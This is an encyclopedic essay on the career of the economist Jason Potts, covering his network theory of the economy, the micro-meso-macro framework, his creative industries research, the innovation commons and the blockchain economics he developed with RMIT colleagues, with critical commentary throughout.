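# The career of the economist Jason Potts, from evolutionary economics to blockchain research

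## Education and the network theory of the economy

Jason Potts is a New Zealand-born economist who has spent most of his career in Australia. He belongs to the school of evolutionary economics, which studies the economy as a process of change in knowledge, technology and rules. This school does not assume that the economy is in equilibrium, a state in which nobody has reason to act differently. He made his name in 2000 with an abstract book about networks, then worked on the creative industries. From 2017 he helped lead the RMIT Blockchain Innovation Hub in Melbourne, which studies the economics of blockchains (shared digital ledgers that many computers keep in agreement, with no single owner).

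Potts took an honours degree in economics at the University of Otago in 1993 and a doctorate at Lincoln University in 1999, both in New Zealand. Lincoln's archive holds his doctoral thesis, though some aggregator websites credit him with degrees from Chicago. He was a lecturer in macroeconomics at the University of Queensland in Brisbane by August 2000, when the university announced that he had won a prize (University of Queensland, 2000). That job overlapped with a research post at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), in the same city. *Why evolutionary realism underpins evolutionary economic analysis and theory* (Dopfer and Potts, 2010) gives his address as both the University of Queensland's economics school and QUT's centre for creative industries. By 2017 he was publishing from RMIT University in Melbourne (Potts, 2017, *Complexity, economics, and innovation policy*), and that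 year he became a Fellow of the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia. RMIT University's profile *Jason Potts* lists him as a Distinguished Professor of Economics.

Potts's work draws on several older traditions. Joseph Schumpeter described capitalism as "creative destruction", in which entrepreneurs bring in products and methods that ruin the old ones. Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could collect the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is scattered among millions of people. Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing a deal. Oliver Williamson then worked out which kinds of deal belong inside a firm and which in a market. Elinor Ostrom studied communities that make their own rules for governing a shared pasture or fishery. All of them wrote about institutions, meaning shared sets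 of rules that let people coordinate, such as a market, a firm, a law or a commons.

Schumpeter and Hayek were the main influences on Potts's early work. In *Evolutionary Economics* (2003), an essay with a classical liberal leaning, Potts defined evolution as "the process of change in an open system", meaning a system that new things can enter, and traced the idea to David Hume and Adam Smith. On this account, Darwin applied to biology a concept that moral philosophers already had, so economists who speak of evolution are not borrowing from biology.

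### The New Evolutionary Microeconomics

Potts's doctoral thesis concerns who can affect whom in a model of the economy. In *First principles of evolutionary microeconomics*, Potts (1999) held that a theory of individual buyers, sellers and firms can be built on either of two foundations. The first is an "integral" space, in which every point is linked to every other. He assigned this to the mainstream tradition that descends from Léon Walras, the nineteenth-century economist who modelled all markets as one set of equations that balance together. The second is a "non-integral" space, in which only some of the possible links exist, and he assigned this to the dissenting schools.

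The fullest independent account of the book Potts made from his thesis is a German-language review by Felix Butschek (2003), *Eine neue Mikroökonomie?* Potts based his model of mainstream economics on the field in physics, which Butschek explains as a space in which all points connect in the same way. Standard theory has this form because each person's action affects everyone else at the same time and in the same way. In such a model, a baker who has bought flour from one miller for ten years has no special tie to that miller. The model also leaves out trade, because everyone already has the best bundle that resources and preferences allow, and the system never leaves equilibrium. Actual deals involve a few people at a time, and markets link people who had no connection before. Potts concluded that economic change is change in the pattern of links, which a theory cannot represent if it assumes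 that every link already exists.

This is a fair description of general equilibrium theory, the formal core of the Walrasian tradition. It fits less well with mainstream work on search, bargaining and unequal information, where the results depend on who meets whom and who knows what. George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz had just won the Nobel Prize for the economics of information when Nightingale and Potts (2001), in *An Alternative Framework For Economics*, briefly dismissed their theories as ad hoc additions to an unchanged core. Nightingale and Potts promised that a theory of connections would do better, but gave no example of a market that it had explained.

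Potts proposed using graph theory to describe the economy. A graph, written G = (V, E), is a set of points V and a set of links E between them. In an economy, the points may be people, firms or pieces of knowledge. Among n points there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links, and a graph that has all of them is called "complete". In Potts's reading, standard theory assumes a complete graph, in which every person is linked to every other.

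A group of six traders, for example, has 6 × 5/2 = 15 possible links. If they stand in a ring and each deals only with the two nearest neighbours, only 6 of those links exist, and an offer from trader 1 takes three steps, through two go-betweens, to reach trader 4 on the far side. Adding a link between traders 1 and 4 reduces the three steps to one, and the go-betweens lose that business, although no trader's tastes, skills or stock have changed. If the original ring instead loses the link between traders 1 and 6, it becomes a line with those two traders five steps apart. One more cut anywhere splits the economy into two groups that cannot trade with each other. On the complete graph, where all 15 links exist, losing the link between traders 1 and 6 hardly matters, since they can still reach each other through any of the other four. Fifteen possible links allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different patterns,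 of which the complete graph is one.

Potts built his theory up from points and links. Connected elements make a system, and any system can be an element in a larger one, so a firm is a system of people and an industry is a system of firms. He called this hierarchy a hyperstructure. Systems with hardly any links are rigid, while systems in which everything connects to everything are volatile, as on a stock exchange, where any movement can set off any other. Potts thought equilibrium theory implicitly assumes such a complete graph, which in his own theory is the least stable arrangement. An economy has to keep what works and still change, so it does best somewhere in between. Potts concluded that "the market works because it is imperfect and not in spite of it." The idea resembles Stuart Kauffman's work on self-organisation in biology, which Nightingale and Potts recommended to their readers,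 but whether it holds for markets is an empirical question.

The people in this economy lack knowledge more than they lack resources. They cannot list every way of combining what they have, let alone try each one, so they rely on rules of thumb, which Potts called "schematic preferences", and revise them with experience. He saw the firm as a place that holds and coordinates knowledge and, according to Butschek, denied that its task is to lower transaction costs. His later research on blockchains, by contrast, bases much of its argument on transaction costs. *Knowledge and markets* (Potts, 2001) described markets as mechanisms that structure knowledge, against the usual view that they process information until they find an equilibrium.

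The International Joseph A. Schumpeter Society gave Potts's *The New Evolutionary Microeconomics* its prize for 2000 before the book was published. The award was worth about 16,000 Australian dollars, and the University of Queensland reported that Potts was the first Australian to win it. According to the society's list of winners, *Schumpeter prize*, he shared it with Brian Loasby of the University of Stirling, an older economist who had also written on knowledge and institutions.

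The publisher's page for Potts's *The New Evolutionary Microeconomics* quotes praise from leading people in the field. Geoffrey Hodgson thought it perhaps the most consequential work in the area since the 1982 book by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter that revived evolutionary economics, and Nelson praised the technical exposition. Journal reviews are better evidence, because the publisher chose these quotations and one of the people quoted is Loasby, the co-winner. Wakeley (2002), reviewing the book for the *Journal of Economic Psychology*, found the central thesis clear and the arguments compelling. Butschek admired the ideas and the breadth of reading but doubted that a new paradigm was close. He wrote that students still learned the old theory because no complete alternative existed, and that a new textbook was some time away. Potts had conceded in his last chapter that much work remained.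 The book is his most cited work on EconPapers, whose page *Details about Jason Potts*, updated in 2026, counts 132 citations to it within that index.

### Micro, meso, macro

A map of the links in an economy does not show what people know or how new things enter the network. Potts took up these questions with Kurt Dopfer of the University of St Gallen in Switzerland and John Foster, a colleague at Queensland. *Micro–meso–macro* (Dopfer, Foster and Potts, 2004) treats the economy as a structure of rules. It uses "rule" very broadly, to include techniques, laws, habits and ways of organising a company.

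Dopfer and colleagues added a third level, meso, between micro, the choices of individuals and firms, and macro, the economy as a whole, and made it the foundation. A meso unit is one rule and the population of people and organisations that have adopted it. Micro then means a single carrier of the rule and its immediate surroundings, and macro means the way many meso units fit together. Economics textbooks tend to treat macro as the sum of micro, but in this framework it cannot be, because the fit between rules is not a property of any single carrier.

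Change takes the form of a "meso trajectory", in which a rule originates, spreads and settles. Self-service shopping is an example. One grocer lets customers take goods from the shelves themselves and pay on the way out. At this stage the grocer has a monopoly on the idea, most such ideas fail, and the existing order begins to break down, since counter clerks have less to do and loose goods no longer suit the shop. Then other shops copy the rule and alter it. Chemists and petrol stations try their own versions, manufacturers redesign their packets to attract customers without a clerk's help, and competition eliminates the unprofitable variants. In the last phase the rule becomes ordinary. Architects design shops around it, new staff learn it on their first day, and profits fall back to normal levels. Dopfer and colleagues add that this stability never quite lasts, because it makes the next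 opportunity easier to see.

The scheme gives economists a common vocabulary for previously separate work, such as studies of learning inside firms and studies of industrial growth. It is less clear what evidence would count against it. Dopfer and colleagues date the turbulent middle phase for a few cases (1924 to 1929 for radio, 1995 to 2002 for internet technologies), but they also warn that the settled phase is not the flat top of an adoption curve, so a researcher cannot identify the phases from a graph of how many people use something. They say most rules are like fashions and disappear before they settle, so the scheme fits both rules that last and rules that vanish. They also attribute recessions to rigid rules in general, where other economists blame rigid wages, but they offer no data for this large claim.

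### Runde's critique and the reply

Dopfer and Potts later wrote *The General Theory of Economic Evolution* (2008), which sets out the framework in 116 pages, deliberately without examples. It rests on an ontology, a statement of what kinds of thing exist, that they had named "evolutionary realism" in a 2004 article. Its three axioms are that everything that exists is an idea, or information, realised in matter and energy; that ideas connect with each other to form structures; and that ideas stabilise and change as they take physical form over time.

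Jochen Runde of Cambridge's Judge Business School examined this foundation at length in *Ontology and the foundations of evolutionary economic theory* (2009), concentrating on the treatment of social rules. Dopfer and Potts quoted his main objections in their reply the following year. Runde thought the opening axiom could not be meant literally. Minerals, plants and the human body all play a part in production, but none of them is the realisation of a human idea, so a literal reading would require a superhuman designer. Dopfer and Potts answered that "idea" at this level means a difference in kind rather than quantity, and does not refer to anyone's thoughts. This removes the need for a designer, but it leaves the axiom meaning little more than that physical things come in different kinds and that the kinds can change.

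Runde also doubted that the axioms added anything, since the micro-meso-macro framework seemed to stand without them. In response, Dopfer and Potts derived the framework from the axioms one at a time. In their derivation, an idea realised in matter gives a rule with a population of carriers, which is the meso unit; connections among ideas give macro structure; and the process of realisation gives the three-phase trajectory. Runde's objection arguably still holds, because these steps are loose. An axiom that ideas stabilise and change does not imply three phases rather than two or five, and a single idea realised once would satisfy the opening axiom without any population.

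The two sides were closer on choice than they sounded. Runde pointed out that people seldom decide to accept the rules they live by, and mostly absorb them without noticing. Dopfer and Potts agreed that people adopt many rules unconsciously, and said that choice was only one part of their account, alongside learning and adaptation. They had a better case against Runde's view that there is no real difference between the rules in people's heads and the rules of the organisations they work for. A firm can redraw its reporting lines while its staff keep their old habits, or staff can change their habits while the reporting lines stay the same, and a theory of change needs to distinguish these cases. Dopfer and Potts admitted that their definitions were open to misreading and that the book was "not a reader's delight", but they kept all of its concepts. They closed with the story of Mozart assuring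 Emperor Joseph II that his symphony had exactly as many notes as it required.

The dispute turned on definitions and derivations, and neither side appealed to an observation that could have settled it. Arithmetic alone can still show, as in the example of the six traders, that two economies with identical members can behave differently if their links differ. A model that assumes every link exists cannot represent that difference. To find out how much it matters in a real market, someone would have to record who deals with whom at two dates and check whether the pattern of links predicts prices, or the survival of firms, better than a model that leaves it out. The meso trajectory would need a test for each phase, fixed before anyone looks at the case. Potts knew that the theory needed methods of this sort. He sketched computer simulations in the thesis, and Foster and Potts (2009), in *A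 micro-meso-macro perspective on the methodology of evolutionary economics*, proposed combining simulation with history and statistics. But he described the main result of the thesis as "methodological and meta-theoretical", and the 2004 paper contains no test of either kind.

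## Studies of creative industries and early-stage innovation

Potts found a subject for his theory among media scholars at QUT. The university opened a Creative Industries Faculty in 2001, the first in the world according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Mapping the creative economy*. It also housed a Centre of Excellence for Creative Industries and Innovation, with money from the Australian Research Council (ARC), a national funder of university research. Stuart Cunningham, who worked on media policy, directed the centre, and John Hartley, who wrote on television and journalism, did research there. Both became regular co-authors with Potts.

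Economists who wrote about the arts had mostly asked why they need subsidy. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, so its costs rise with everyone else's wages while its output stays the same. Potts (2008), in *Art and innovation*, argued that the arts are valuable because new songs, styles and designs are experiments, and economies grow through new ideas. He called this "change value". Potts (2009), in *Why the creative industries matter to economic evolution*, argued that economists neglected this value because they assumed equilibrium. If everybody already knows everything, nobody gains by trying something new, so economists who assume equilibrium can treat art only as consumption.

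### Social network markets

In 1998 the British culture ministry defined the creative industries as those that start from individual creativity and can make money from intellectual property. In *Social network markets* (2008), Potts, Cunningham, Hartley and Paul Ormerod, an economist at the London firm Volterra, wanted a different definition because neurosurgeons, firefighters and nurses are also creative at work. They defined the creative industries by how people choose, as markets marked by "adoption of novel ideas within social networks for production and consumption".

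Potts and his co-authors imagined a scale on which buyers at one end look only at the product and buyers at the other look only at what other people choose. Someone buying flour has bought it many times and is near the first end. Someone choosing a film that opened yesterday has no experience of it, so reviews, ticket sales and friends' opinions count for more. Producers don't know which titles will sell either, so they release many and wait to see.

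One of the signals that Potts and colleagues mention is a crowded restaurant. Suppose two restaurants open side by side at the same time, with no reviews. The first couple tosses a coin and goes left. The next party slightly prefers the menu on the right, but sees diners only on the left and follows them, assuming the food there is better. The third party sees two occupied tables and does the same. Eventually the left-hand restaurant is full and the other is empty, though the cooking may be equally good. If the coin had landed the other way, the right-hand restaurant would have filled instead, and nobody could have predicted the result from the menus.

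People follow crowds for more than one reason, however. A diner choosing between two restaurants may treat full tables as a clue about the food, but no longer needs the clue after eating at both. A teenager who wants the same trainers as friends benefits from matching them, even when well informed about the trainers. Potts and his co-authors describe both motives without separating them. The difference matters for their claim that a market leaves the creative industries as it matures, because experience removes the diner's reason to follow the crowd but not the teenager's.

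The new definition moved museums, heritage and the classical repertoire from the creative industries to the education system, on the ground that their value is settled. It added sport, tourism and monster truck rallies, as well as nanotechnology and other new science for as long as its worth is uncertain. Cars qualified in the early twentieth century but mostly ceased to later. Potts and colleagues called a market's place on their scale an empirical question, but a statistical office cannot use the definition to count firms or jobs until someone sets a measure and a cut-off point.

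### Four models and the evidence for them

Potts and Cunningham turned to the whole economy in *Four models of the creative industries* (2008). The models differ in what these industries do for everyone else, as Cunningham, in *The parallel universes of innovation policy and creative industries policy*, explained in a talk that year:

- **Welfare:** the arts draw money from the rest of the economy, because the market will not support them.
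- **Competition:** broadcasters, publishers and record companies behave like other industries and have a neutral effect.
- **Growth:** the creative industries expand faster than the economy and help to drive it, partly because many designers and writers work for firms in other sectors.
- **Innovation:** the creative industries coordinate the spread of new ideas, so they matter to every sector. Cunningham called this model the most speculative.

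Potts and Cunningham compared the models with data on growth, employment, entrepreneurship, income and profit in many countries over about a decade. Value added and employment in the creative industries had grown about twice as fast as the average for all industries. *Four models of the creative industries* reports that growth models fit the data well, "but not everywhere". Potts later called the evidence for relative growth "overwhelming". These figures came from national mapping exercises, which count industries in the older way, so they do not test the theory of social network markets.

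Fast growth does not show which model is right either. Potts listed several ordinary causes of growth, including investment, better-educated staff, cheaper computing and customers who spend more on entertainment as they grow richer. He acknowledged that nobody had measured how much each contributed. If rising incomes explain most of the growth, the competition model fits as well as the growth model. Potts also observed that every industry grows faster than average at some stage.

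Potts leaned towards the innovation model. Robert Solow had found that increases in labour and capital left much of the growth in national output unexplained, and economists attributed the rest to technology. Potts guessed that growth in the creative industries would have a similar unexplained part, which might reflect how they help people adopt new things, but he had not calculated it. He saw a role for these industries in every phase of the meso trajectory: music and publishing try out ideas, advertising spreads them, and design fits them into daily life. He also suggested that societies with restricted media do not evolve economically, citing Communist Russia, North Korea and the two Germanies. Those comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the media, because the communist states also restricted private property and open markets, which Potts himself counted as preconditions.

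Later figures give the growth model weaker support. In the Australian census, creative employment grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 2006 and 2011, compared with 2.0 per cent for all industries. Estimates by the Australian Department of Infrastructure for 2008–09 to 2022–23 show that cultural and creative activity grew, but by less than some other parts of the economy. The innovation model has stronger support in Britain, where Frontier Economics' *Creative spillovers* (2023) found that knowledge from the creative industries helps firms in other sectors to innovate, which is closer to the evidence the model needs.

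### Garnham's objection and *Cultural Science*

The choice of model affected who could ask for public money. Australia's 460-million-dollar tax concession for research and development excluded the arts, humanities and social sciences. Cunningham lobbied a senior official in Queensland, who asked him whether he wanted the government to give up on curing cancer and pay for reality television.

Nicholas Garnham, a British scholar of media economics, attacked the idea of creative industries in 2005. In Cunningham's summary, Garnham thought it brought the language of business and technology into cultural policy and weakened culture's proper claim to public support. He wanted policy to focus again on the power of media conglomerates and on fair access for audiences, and he named Schumpeterian thinking about entrepreneurs among his targets. Cunningham chose not to answer the criticism in his talk.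 Potts and colleagues, who cited Garnham's article, accepted that their definition gave up a political view of culture and counted this as a gain because the older view had underrated the role of markets.

That reply does not refute Garnham's point about power, and the theory of social network markets may even strengthen it. If people choose films and songs by watching what others choose, a company that controls the charts, the front page or the recommendations can influence demand without improving anything it sells.

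Hartley and Potts moved the programme further from economics in their book *Cultural Science* (2014). They argued that culture forms groups, which produce knowledge and new ideas. The name dates from the 2008 article, where it meant the study of changing cultural phenomena and the institutions they form.

### Measuring cities

Potts also tried to measure creativity in cities. In *The CCI Creative City Index (CCI-CCI)*, Hartley, Potts and MacDonald (2012) compared Brisbane, Melbourne, Berlin, Bremen, Cardiff and London. The index has eight dimensions. Some are common in city rankings, such as the size of the creative industries and the scale of cultural amenities. Others cover what residents make and share, including user-created content and "microproductivity", the index's term for the output of consumers in online networks.

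The cities differed far more on these new dimensions than on the familiar ones. In *The Creative City Index*, Hartley and Potts noted that rich cities have similar cultural spending per head or numbers of hotels, and concluded that earlier rankings had missed something. The pilot shows that the new measures can separate cities that older ones rank close together, but it does not establish that they measure creativity, because a noisy measure also spreads cities out. If researchers count uploads to one website, for example, a city whose residents prefer a rival site will score badly however much they produce. A harder test would be whether a city's score predicts its new firms or its arrivals of skilled workers some years later better than the older rankings do.

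### The rise and fall of windsurfing

Potts's most detailed case study, *Why Does Sports Equipment Sometimes Become Too Sophisticated and Expensive* (Thomas and Potts, 2017), is about windsurfing. It applies an argument he had made with Peter Earl that creative producers tend to overshoot their markets, because rivals at the top keep adding complexity to outdo each other until ordinary customers can no longer follow or afford the result. Earl and Potts based the idea partly on Hyman Minsky's account of how financial booms cause their own crises. For the windsurfing study, Stuart Thomas, a colleague at RMIT, drew on trade publications and 615 minutes of interviews with ten Australian retailers, importers, manufacturers and former elite competitors.

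Windsurfing began as a cheap and sociable pastime. Early boards were heavy plastic, and firms that had made buckets or lavatory seats could produce them. Europeans had bought nearly a million by the end of 1981. Then sailors in Hawaii developed short, light boards for big waves, and manufacturers hired star riders and built equipment to suit them. A handmade race board cost $2,500 to $3,000, and one former competitor recalled that staying at the top cost $10,000 to $12,000 a year. Windsurfing schools found that selling boards paid better than teaching, and many closed, which cut off the supply of beginners. In 1985 the recreational market crashed and several of the largest mass producers went bankrupt.

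Thomas and Potts found "clear support" for overshooting, and the earlier journal version is titled *How industry competition ruined windsurfing*. The interviews show how people in the trade understood the decline. One importer remembered customers who bought advanced boards, "sunk to the bottom, hated the sport and left." But Thomas interviewed nobody who had simply tried windsurfing and given up, and he had no second sport for comparison.

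The figures are also unreliable. One retailer said a manufacturer's representative had told him that annual world sales had fallen from 700,000 boards to 70,000. Another passage from the interviews puts the peak at more than 50 shops in Victoria and 100 to 120 along the eastern seaboard, but the chapter later gives a peak of about 120 for Victoria alone, falling to fewer than 12 by 2000. Depending on which peak is right, the number of shops in Victoria fell by about three-quarters or nine-tenths.

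The French pen maker BiC entered the market on a large scale in 1981 with a package at around 700 US dollars, 30 to 50 per cent below other brands, and continued to make simple equipment for beginners. If price and difficulty alone drove people away, these boards should have kept them. The interviews suggest that people also left because advertising had made the simple boards look foolish. They had taken up windsurfing because their friends did it, and left when it stopped being fashionable. That sounds like a social network market in reverse, and would not require any overshooting in the equipment itself. Annual sales and prices for each type of board could help to separate the two explanations.

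### The innovation commons

Potts also studied the earliest stage of innovation, before there are firms to compete, as in the beginnings of windsurfing. An ARC Future Fellowship worth 860,000 Australian dollars supported this work from 2012 to 2016. He set out the theory in a 2016 paper with Darcy Allen, later his co-author on blockchains, and in a book, *Innovation Commons* (2019). Schumpeter's account of innovation starts with an entrepreneur who sees an opportunity. Potts asked how anyone comes to see it, and answered that enthusiasts first pool what they know. An innovation commons is a group that does this before anyone knows how to turn the technology into a business.

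Of three people who own an early sailboard, one might know why the mast joint breaks, another which winds suit a beginner, and the third what local families would pay. None of them can tell alone whether a business is possible, so each person's secret is worth little to them, and they gain more from hearing the other two. An owner does better to share as long as B > pV, where B is the value of what the others will tell, p is the chance of turning one's own secret into a business, which is close to zero at the start, and V is the profit from that business.

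The inequality holds only if people who keep quiet lose access to B. Otherwise members do best by listening and saying nothing, and the sharing stops. Potts drew on Ostrom's studies of fishing and farming communities that last because they decide who belongs, watch what members do and penalise those who take too much. A club of enthusiasts can use milder versions of the same rules, such as giving credit for good ideas and shutting out people who only take. But success weakens the group, because p rises as members learn what the technology is good for, and some of them then do better by leaving to start firms and guarding what they know. Potts therefore expected most innovation commons to be temporary.

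Research on sport supports part of this account. Thomas and Potts cite Sonali Shah's study of windsurfing, skateboarding and snowboarding, which found that users produced most of the key innovations before the mass market grew. Some of these users already made equipment for sale, and some later founded companies. They often worked in voluntary groups that shared ideas freely. Christoph Hienerth found something similar in rodeo kayaking, where paddlers worked out new ways to shape boats and then sold the boats.

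The origin of windsurfing itself fits Potts's theory less well. Hoyle Schweitzer and Jim Drake filed for a patent on the sailboard in 1968, and Schweitzer spent most of the 1970s fighting manufacturers over it. The freer experiments in Hawaii came after companies were already selling boards in large numbers. In Potts's theory, the community comes before firms and patents, but here they came before at least one of the sport's most inventive communities. The subtitle of his book, *The Origin of Economic Growth*, is also a much larger claim than such histories can support. Historians hear mostly about groups whose technology succeeded, so it is hard to know how often people pool information without producing anything successful.

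Surveys avoid that bias because they sample people regardless of outcome. In a 2014 chapter, Potts and Shehadeh used HILDA, a yearly survey of the same Australian households, to look for "compensating differentials", such as pay that people give up for work they enjoy. Repeated interviews allow a comparison of one person's pay before and after a move into creative work, which is fairer than comparing musicians with accountants. The samples are small, though. In *Creative workers*, Zawadzki and Wojdyło (2018) found 455 creative workers among 7,340 people in HILDA, an average of about 17 in each of 27 occupations.

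Pay records also leave out the links between people that Potts's theories depend on. To test the idea of social network markets, researchers could show some listeners how often others had downloaded a song, hide the figure from the rest, and compare the two groups' choices. To test the idea of the innovation commons, they would need dated records of who shared what with whom, from clubs whose technology failed as well as from those that produced an industry.

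## Blockchain economics with Sinclair Davidson, Chris Berg and Darcy Allen

By 2016 Potts was writing about blockchain, which was then at an early stage. He did most of this work with his RMIT colleagues Sinclair Davidson, Chris Berg and Darcy Allen.

Sinclair Davidson shared Potts's interest in innovation policy and intellectual property. Their earliest joint papers in RMIT University's publication list date from 2016 and include one on the social costs of innovation policy. In 2017 they applied Mancur Olson's idea of the state as a "stationary bandit" to intellectual property. Olson's bandit is a ruler who settles down to tax people regularly and so has a reason to let them prosper. Darcy Allen had worked with Potts on the innovation commons, and in 2016 the two published a chapter with Trent MacDonald on how blockchains might affect banking.

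Chris Berg wrote on regulation and political economy. Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* lists his 2017 working papers, including one on populism as a problem of transaction costs and another on the lessons of ancient Near Eastern diplomacy for blockchains. He also wrote *Blockchains Industrialise Trust* with Davidson and Potts that year. In *Research Landscape of the novel emerging field of Cryptoeconomics*, Alaşık and Yıldırım (2024) mapped 171 papers from 2017 to 2023 and found that Potts and Berg had written six together, more than any other pair.

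### A classical liberal outlook

The four share a classical liberal outlook, which favours private property, open markets and limits on state power. The Conversation lists Potts as an adjunct fellow of the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank in Melbourne. His paper with Davidson on the stationary bandit appeared in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Libertarianism.org has a profile of Allen. In 2020 the four and Aaron Lane published *Unfreeze*, a plan for economic growth after the pandemic, through the American Institute for Economic Research, another free-market think tank.

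In a 2003 essay for Policy, the magazine of the Centre for Independent Studies in Sydney, Potts argued that dictators and planners are never cleverer than the systems they try to control. He granted that markets can produce very unequal incomes and frequent instability, and that central planning would be better if the only goal were to allocate known resources efficiently. He still favoured markets because many people in them try different solutions and the better ones spread. He makes a similar case against central record-keepers in his work on blockchains.

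### How blockchains and smart contracts work

A ledger records who owns what and who has agreed to what. Usually one trusted body keeps it, as a bank does with balances and a land office with titles. Digital money is hard to run without a bank because anyone can copy a computer file and try to spend the same coin twice. Bitcoin, which someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described in 2008, solved this by giving every computer in a network a copy of the whole ledger.

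Arruñada (2017), in *Blockchain's Struggle to Deliver Impersonal Exchange*, describes a payment from A to B. A's software proposes a change to the ledger that lowers A's balance and raises B's. The proposal spreads across the network, where specialised users called miners compete to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of trial and error. Other miners check the winner's answer, which is easy to do, and the winner then adds a new "block" of payments to the ledger and receives new coins.

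Each block also contains a short code, called a hash, that depends on the contents of the block before it. If A later alters an old payment, the codes no longer match and everyone can see the tampering. To hide it, A would have to rebuild every later block faster than all the other miners extend the chain, which in principle takes more than half of the network's computing power. These rules make cheating unprofitable rather than impossible, as Ito (2024) puts it in *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics*. Ethereum, a later blockchain, stopped using the puzzles in 2022. Its users now put up coins as a deposit and can lose them if they misreport.

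A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement when its conditions are met. Nick Szabo, who proposed the idea in the 1990s, compared it to a vending machine, which takes the coins and releases the drink without a cashier or a court. A smart contract might hold a buyer's deposit and pay it to the seller on a fixed date, and neither of them could stop the payment. But the program can act only on what the ledger records. For anything else, such as the price of oil or the arrival of a ship, it needs a supplier of outside data, called an oracle.

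### Institutional cryptoeconomics

In March 2016, Davidson, Potts and Primavera De Filippi, a legal scholar at Harvard and the French research agency CNRS, argued in *Economics of Blockchain* that a blockchain is a way of organising people, so economists should compare it with firms, markets and governments. Economists had mostly treated blockchains as a new kind of money or a cheaper way to process information. In a longer statement of their argument, which the P2P Foundation reproduces, the three described a blockchain as a "spontaneous organization", which coordinates people as a market does, governs itself as a commons does and has a constitution like a nation state's.

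Ito counts this paper among the first academic works to mention cryptoeconomics, a term Ethereum's developers had introduced for the design of incentives in such networks. Ito also complains that the field has little contact with economics, but this is less true of Potts and his colleagues, who start from the work of Coase and Williamson and call their approach institutional cryptoeconomics.

Davidson, de Filippi and Potts (2018) give the fullest statement of the theory in *Blockchains and the economic institutions of capitalism*. They argue that a modern economy depends on ledgers, and that people have to trust whoever keeps them. Governments and large companies spend heavily to earn that trust, and they can also profit from it, because everyone who wants to trade needs their records. A blockchain lets people agree on the facts without a trusted record-keeper.

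The next part of the argument is about why firms exist. No contract can cover everything that might happen, and a partner may exploit the gaps. The danger is greatest when one side has paid for something that has little value outside the deal. Williamson argued that one remedy is a single owner for both sides, who can decide what the contract doesn't cover. If a shared ledger exposes cheating and a smart contract pays automatically, partners have less opportunity to exploit each other, so some activity can move outside the firm.

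Suppose a coffee roaster in Melbourne wants a rare variety that no other roaster buys, and a farm in Colombia would have to replant its fields to grow it. Once the trees are planted, the roaster can claim that a shipment arrived damp and offer half the price. The farmer foresees this and refuses to plant. The roaster could buy the farm to end the dispute over price, but it would then have to manage fields on another continent.

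With a blockchain, the farm, the shipping line and the roaster record each handover on the same ledger, and none of them can quietly change it later. A sensor in the container reports the moisture. The roaster locks the money in a smart contract in advance, and the contract pays the farm if the coffee reaches port dry and on time. Suppose an ordinary contract costs the two sides $900 a shipment in checking, disputes and risk, common ownership costs $600 in extra management, and the ledger costs $400. Without the ledger, the roaster should buy the farm, because common ownership is cheaper than an ordinary contract. The ledger is cheaper still, so the farm can stay independent.

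In *Understanding the Blockchain Economy* (2019), Berg, Davidson and Potts called businesses organised along these lines "V-form" organisations. Their chapter *The V-form organisation and the future of the firm* begins with the company run as a single unit and the later company with separate divisions. In the V-form, companies at successive stages of production coordinate through a shared ledger instead of a common owner. Allen, Alastair Berg and Markey-Towler predicted in *Blockchain and Supply Chains* (2019) that such ledgers would move economic power towards the two ends of a supply chain. In the coffee example, that would help the farm.

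Davidson and colleagues also considered another explanation of the firm, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's argument that a team needs a boss to watch for slacking because it is hard to tell who did what. Davidson and colleagues thought a blockchain could spread this task among the members. Their main example was Backfeed, an experimental system on Ethereum whose members rated each other's contributions. Good ratings earned members transferable tokens and a non-transferable reputation score that gave them more influence. Members also gained reputation by rating other people's work usefully.

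That last rule has a weakness that resembles Potts's social network markets. If members find a rating useful mainly when it matches their own, each member has a reason to guess what the others will say. Ito describes the same danger in systems where people stake tokens on a vote and lose them if they are in the minority, but adds that experiments suggest it matters less in practice than in theory.

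In their 2018 article, Davidson and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether any of the hype about blockchains was justified, and they acknowledged that Bitcoin was far slower and more expensive than Visa. They thought blockchains might take over only the parts of a firm's work that people can specify completely in advance, and that the larger effect might be on activities nobody had yet found worth organising, such as paying social media users for their posts.

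They also conceded that if firms exist for reasons other than opportunism, blockchains might raise productivity without bringing an institutional revolution. Potts himself had once given such a reason, that firms hold and coordinate knowledge. On that view, even if a ledger prevented all cheating, the roaster might still buy the farm so that its tasters and the growers could work together every day on how soil and drying affect the flavour.

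### The cost of trust

The possible savings from blockchain depend partly on how much work goes into maintaining trust. In *The Cost of Trust: A Pilot Study* (2018), Mikayla Novak, Potts and Davidson tried to measure that work by classifying jobs and counting those that maintain trust. Such a count can suggest how much an economy spends on trust, but not how much of that spending a blockchain would save.

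An auditor, for example, may match a company's invoices to its bank records, then open boxes in a warehouse to check that the stock exists. A shared ledger could do much of the matching, but the warehouse visit would still be necessary because a ledger preserves entries whether or not they are true. Judges and managers also maintain trust, often by deciding cases that existing rules don't cover. Blockchains also create work maintaining trust, for people who check the code of smart contracts or supply them with data. A better estimate would divide jobs into tasks, then compare companies that adopted a shared ledger with similar companies that did not.

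### Objections from outside the ledger

Potts's claims became bolder after the 2018 article. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Capitalism after Satoshi* (2020), he argued in a later talk that a blockchain economy destroys a corporate economy much as markets destroyed feudalism. In 2021 he suggested that blockchain might rival electricity. Davidson and Potts wrote in *Institutional cryptoeconomics* (2022) that blockchain "will dramatically change economic behaviour", although the 2018 article had left open whether it would even make markets more efficient.

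Arruñada, an economist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, had already argued that blockchains would create new intermediaries as well as remove old ones. In the coffee example, someone has to certify the moisture sensor, guard it against tampering and check that the sacks contain the right variety. If these services add $300 a shipment, they bring the ledger's cost to $700, and the roaster does better to buy the farm. Arruñada expected that such specialists would mostly be firms, so he thought it debatable whether blockchains favour markets over firms.

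Arruñada also used Hayek's argument against central planning to criticize smart contracts. Hayek had said that planners could not collect people's knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. People often need this kind of knowledge to complete a contract, and Arruñada doubted that programmers could write it into code beforehand. This objection is awkward for Potts because his own case against planning rests on the same argument.

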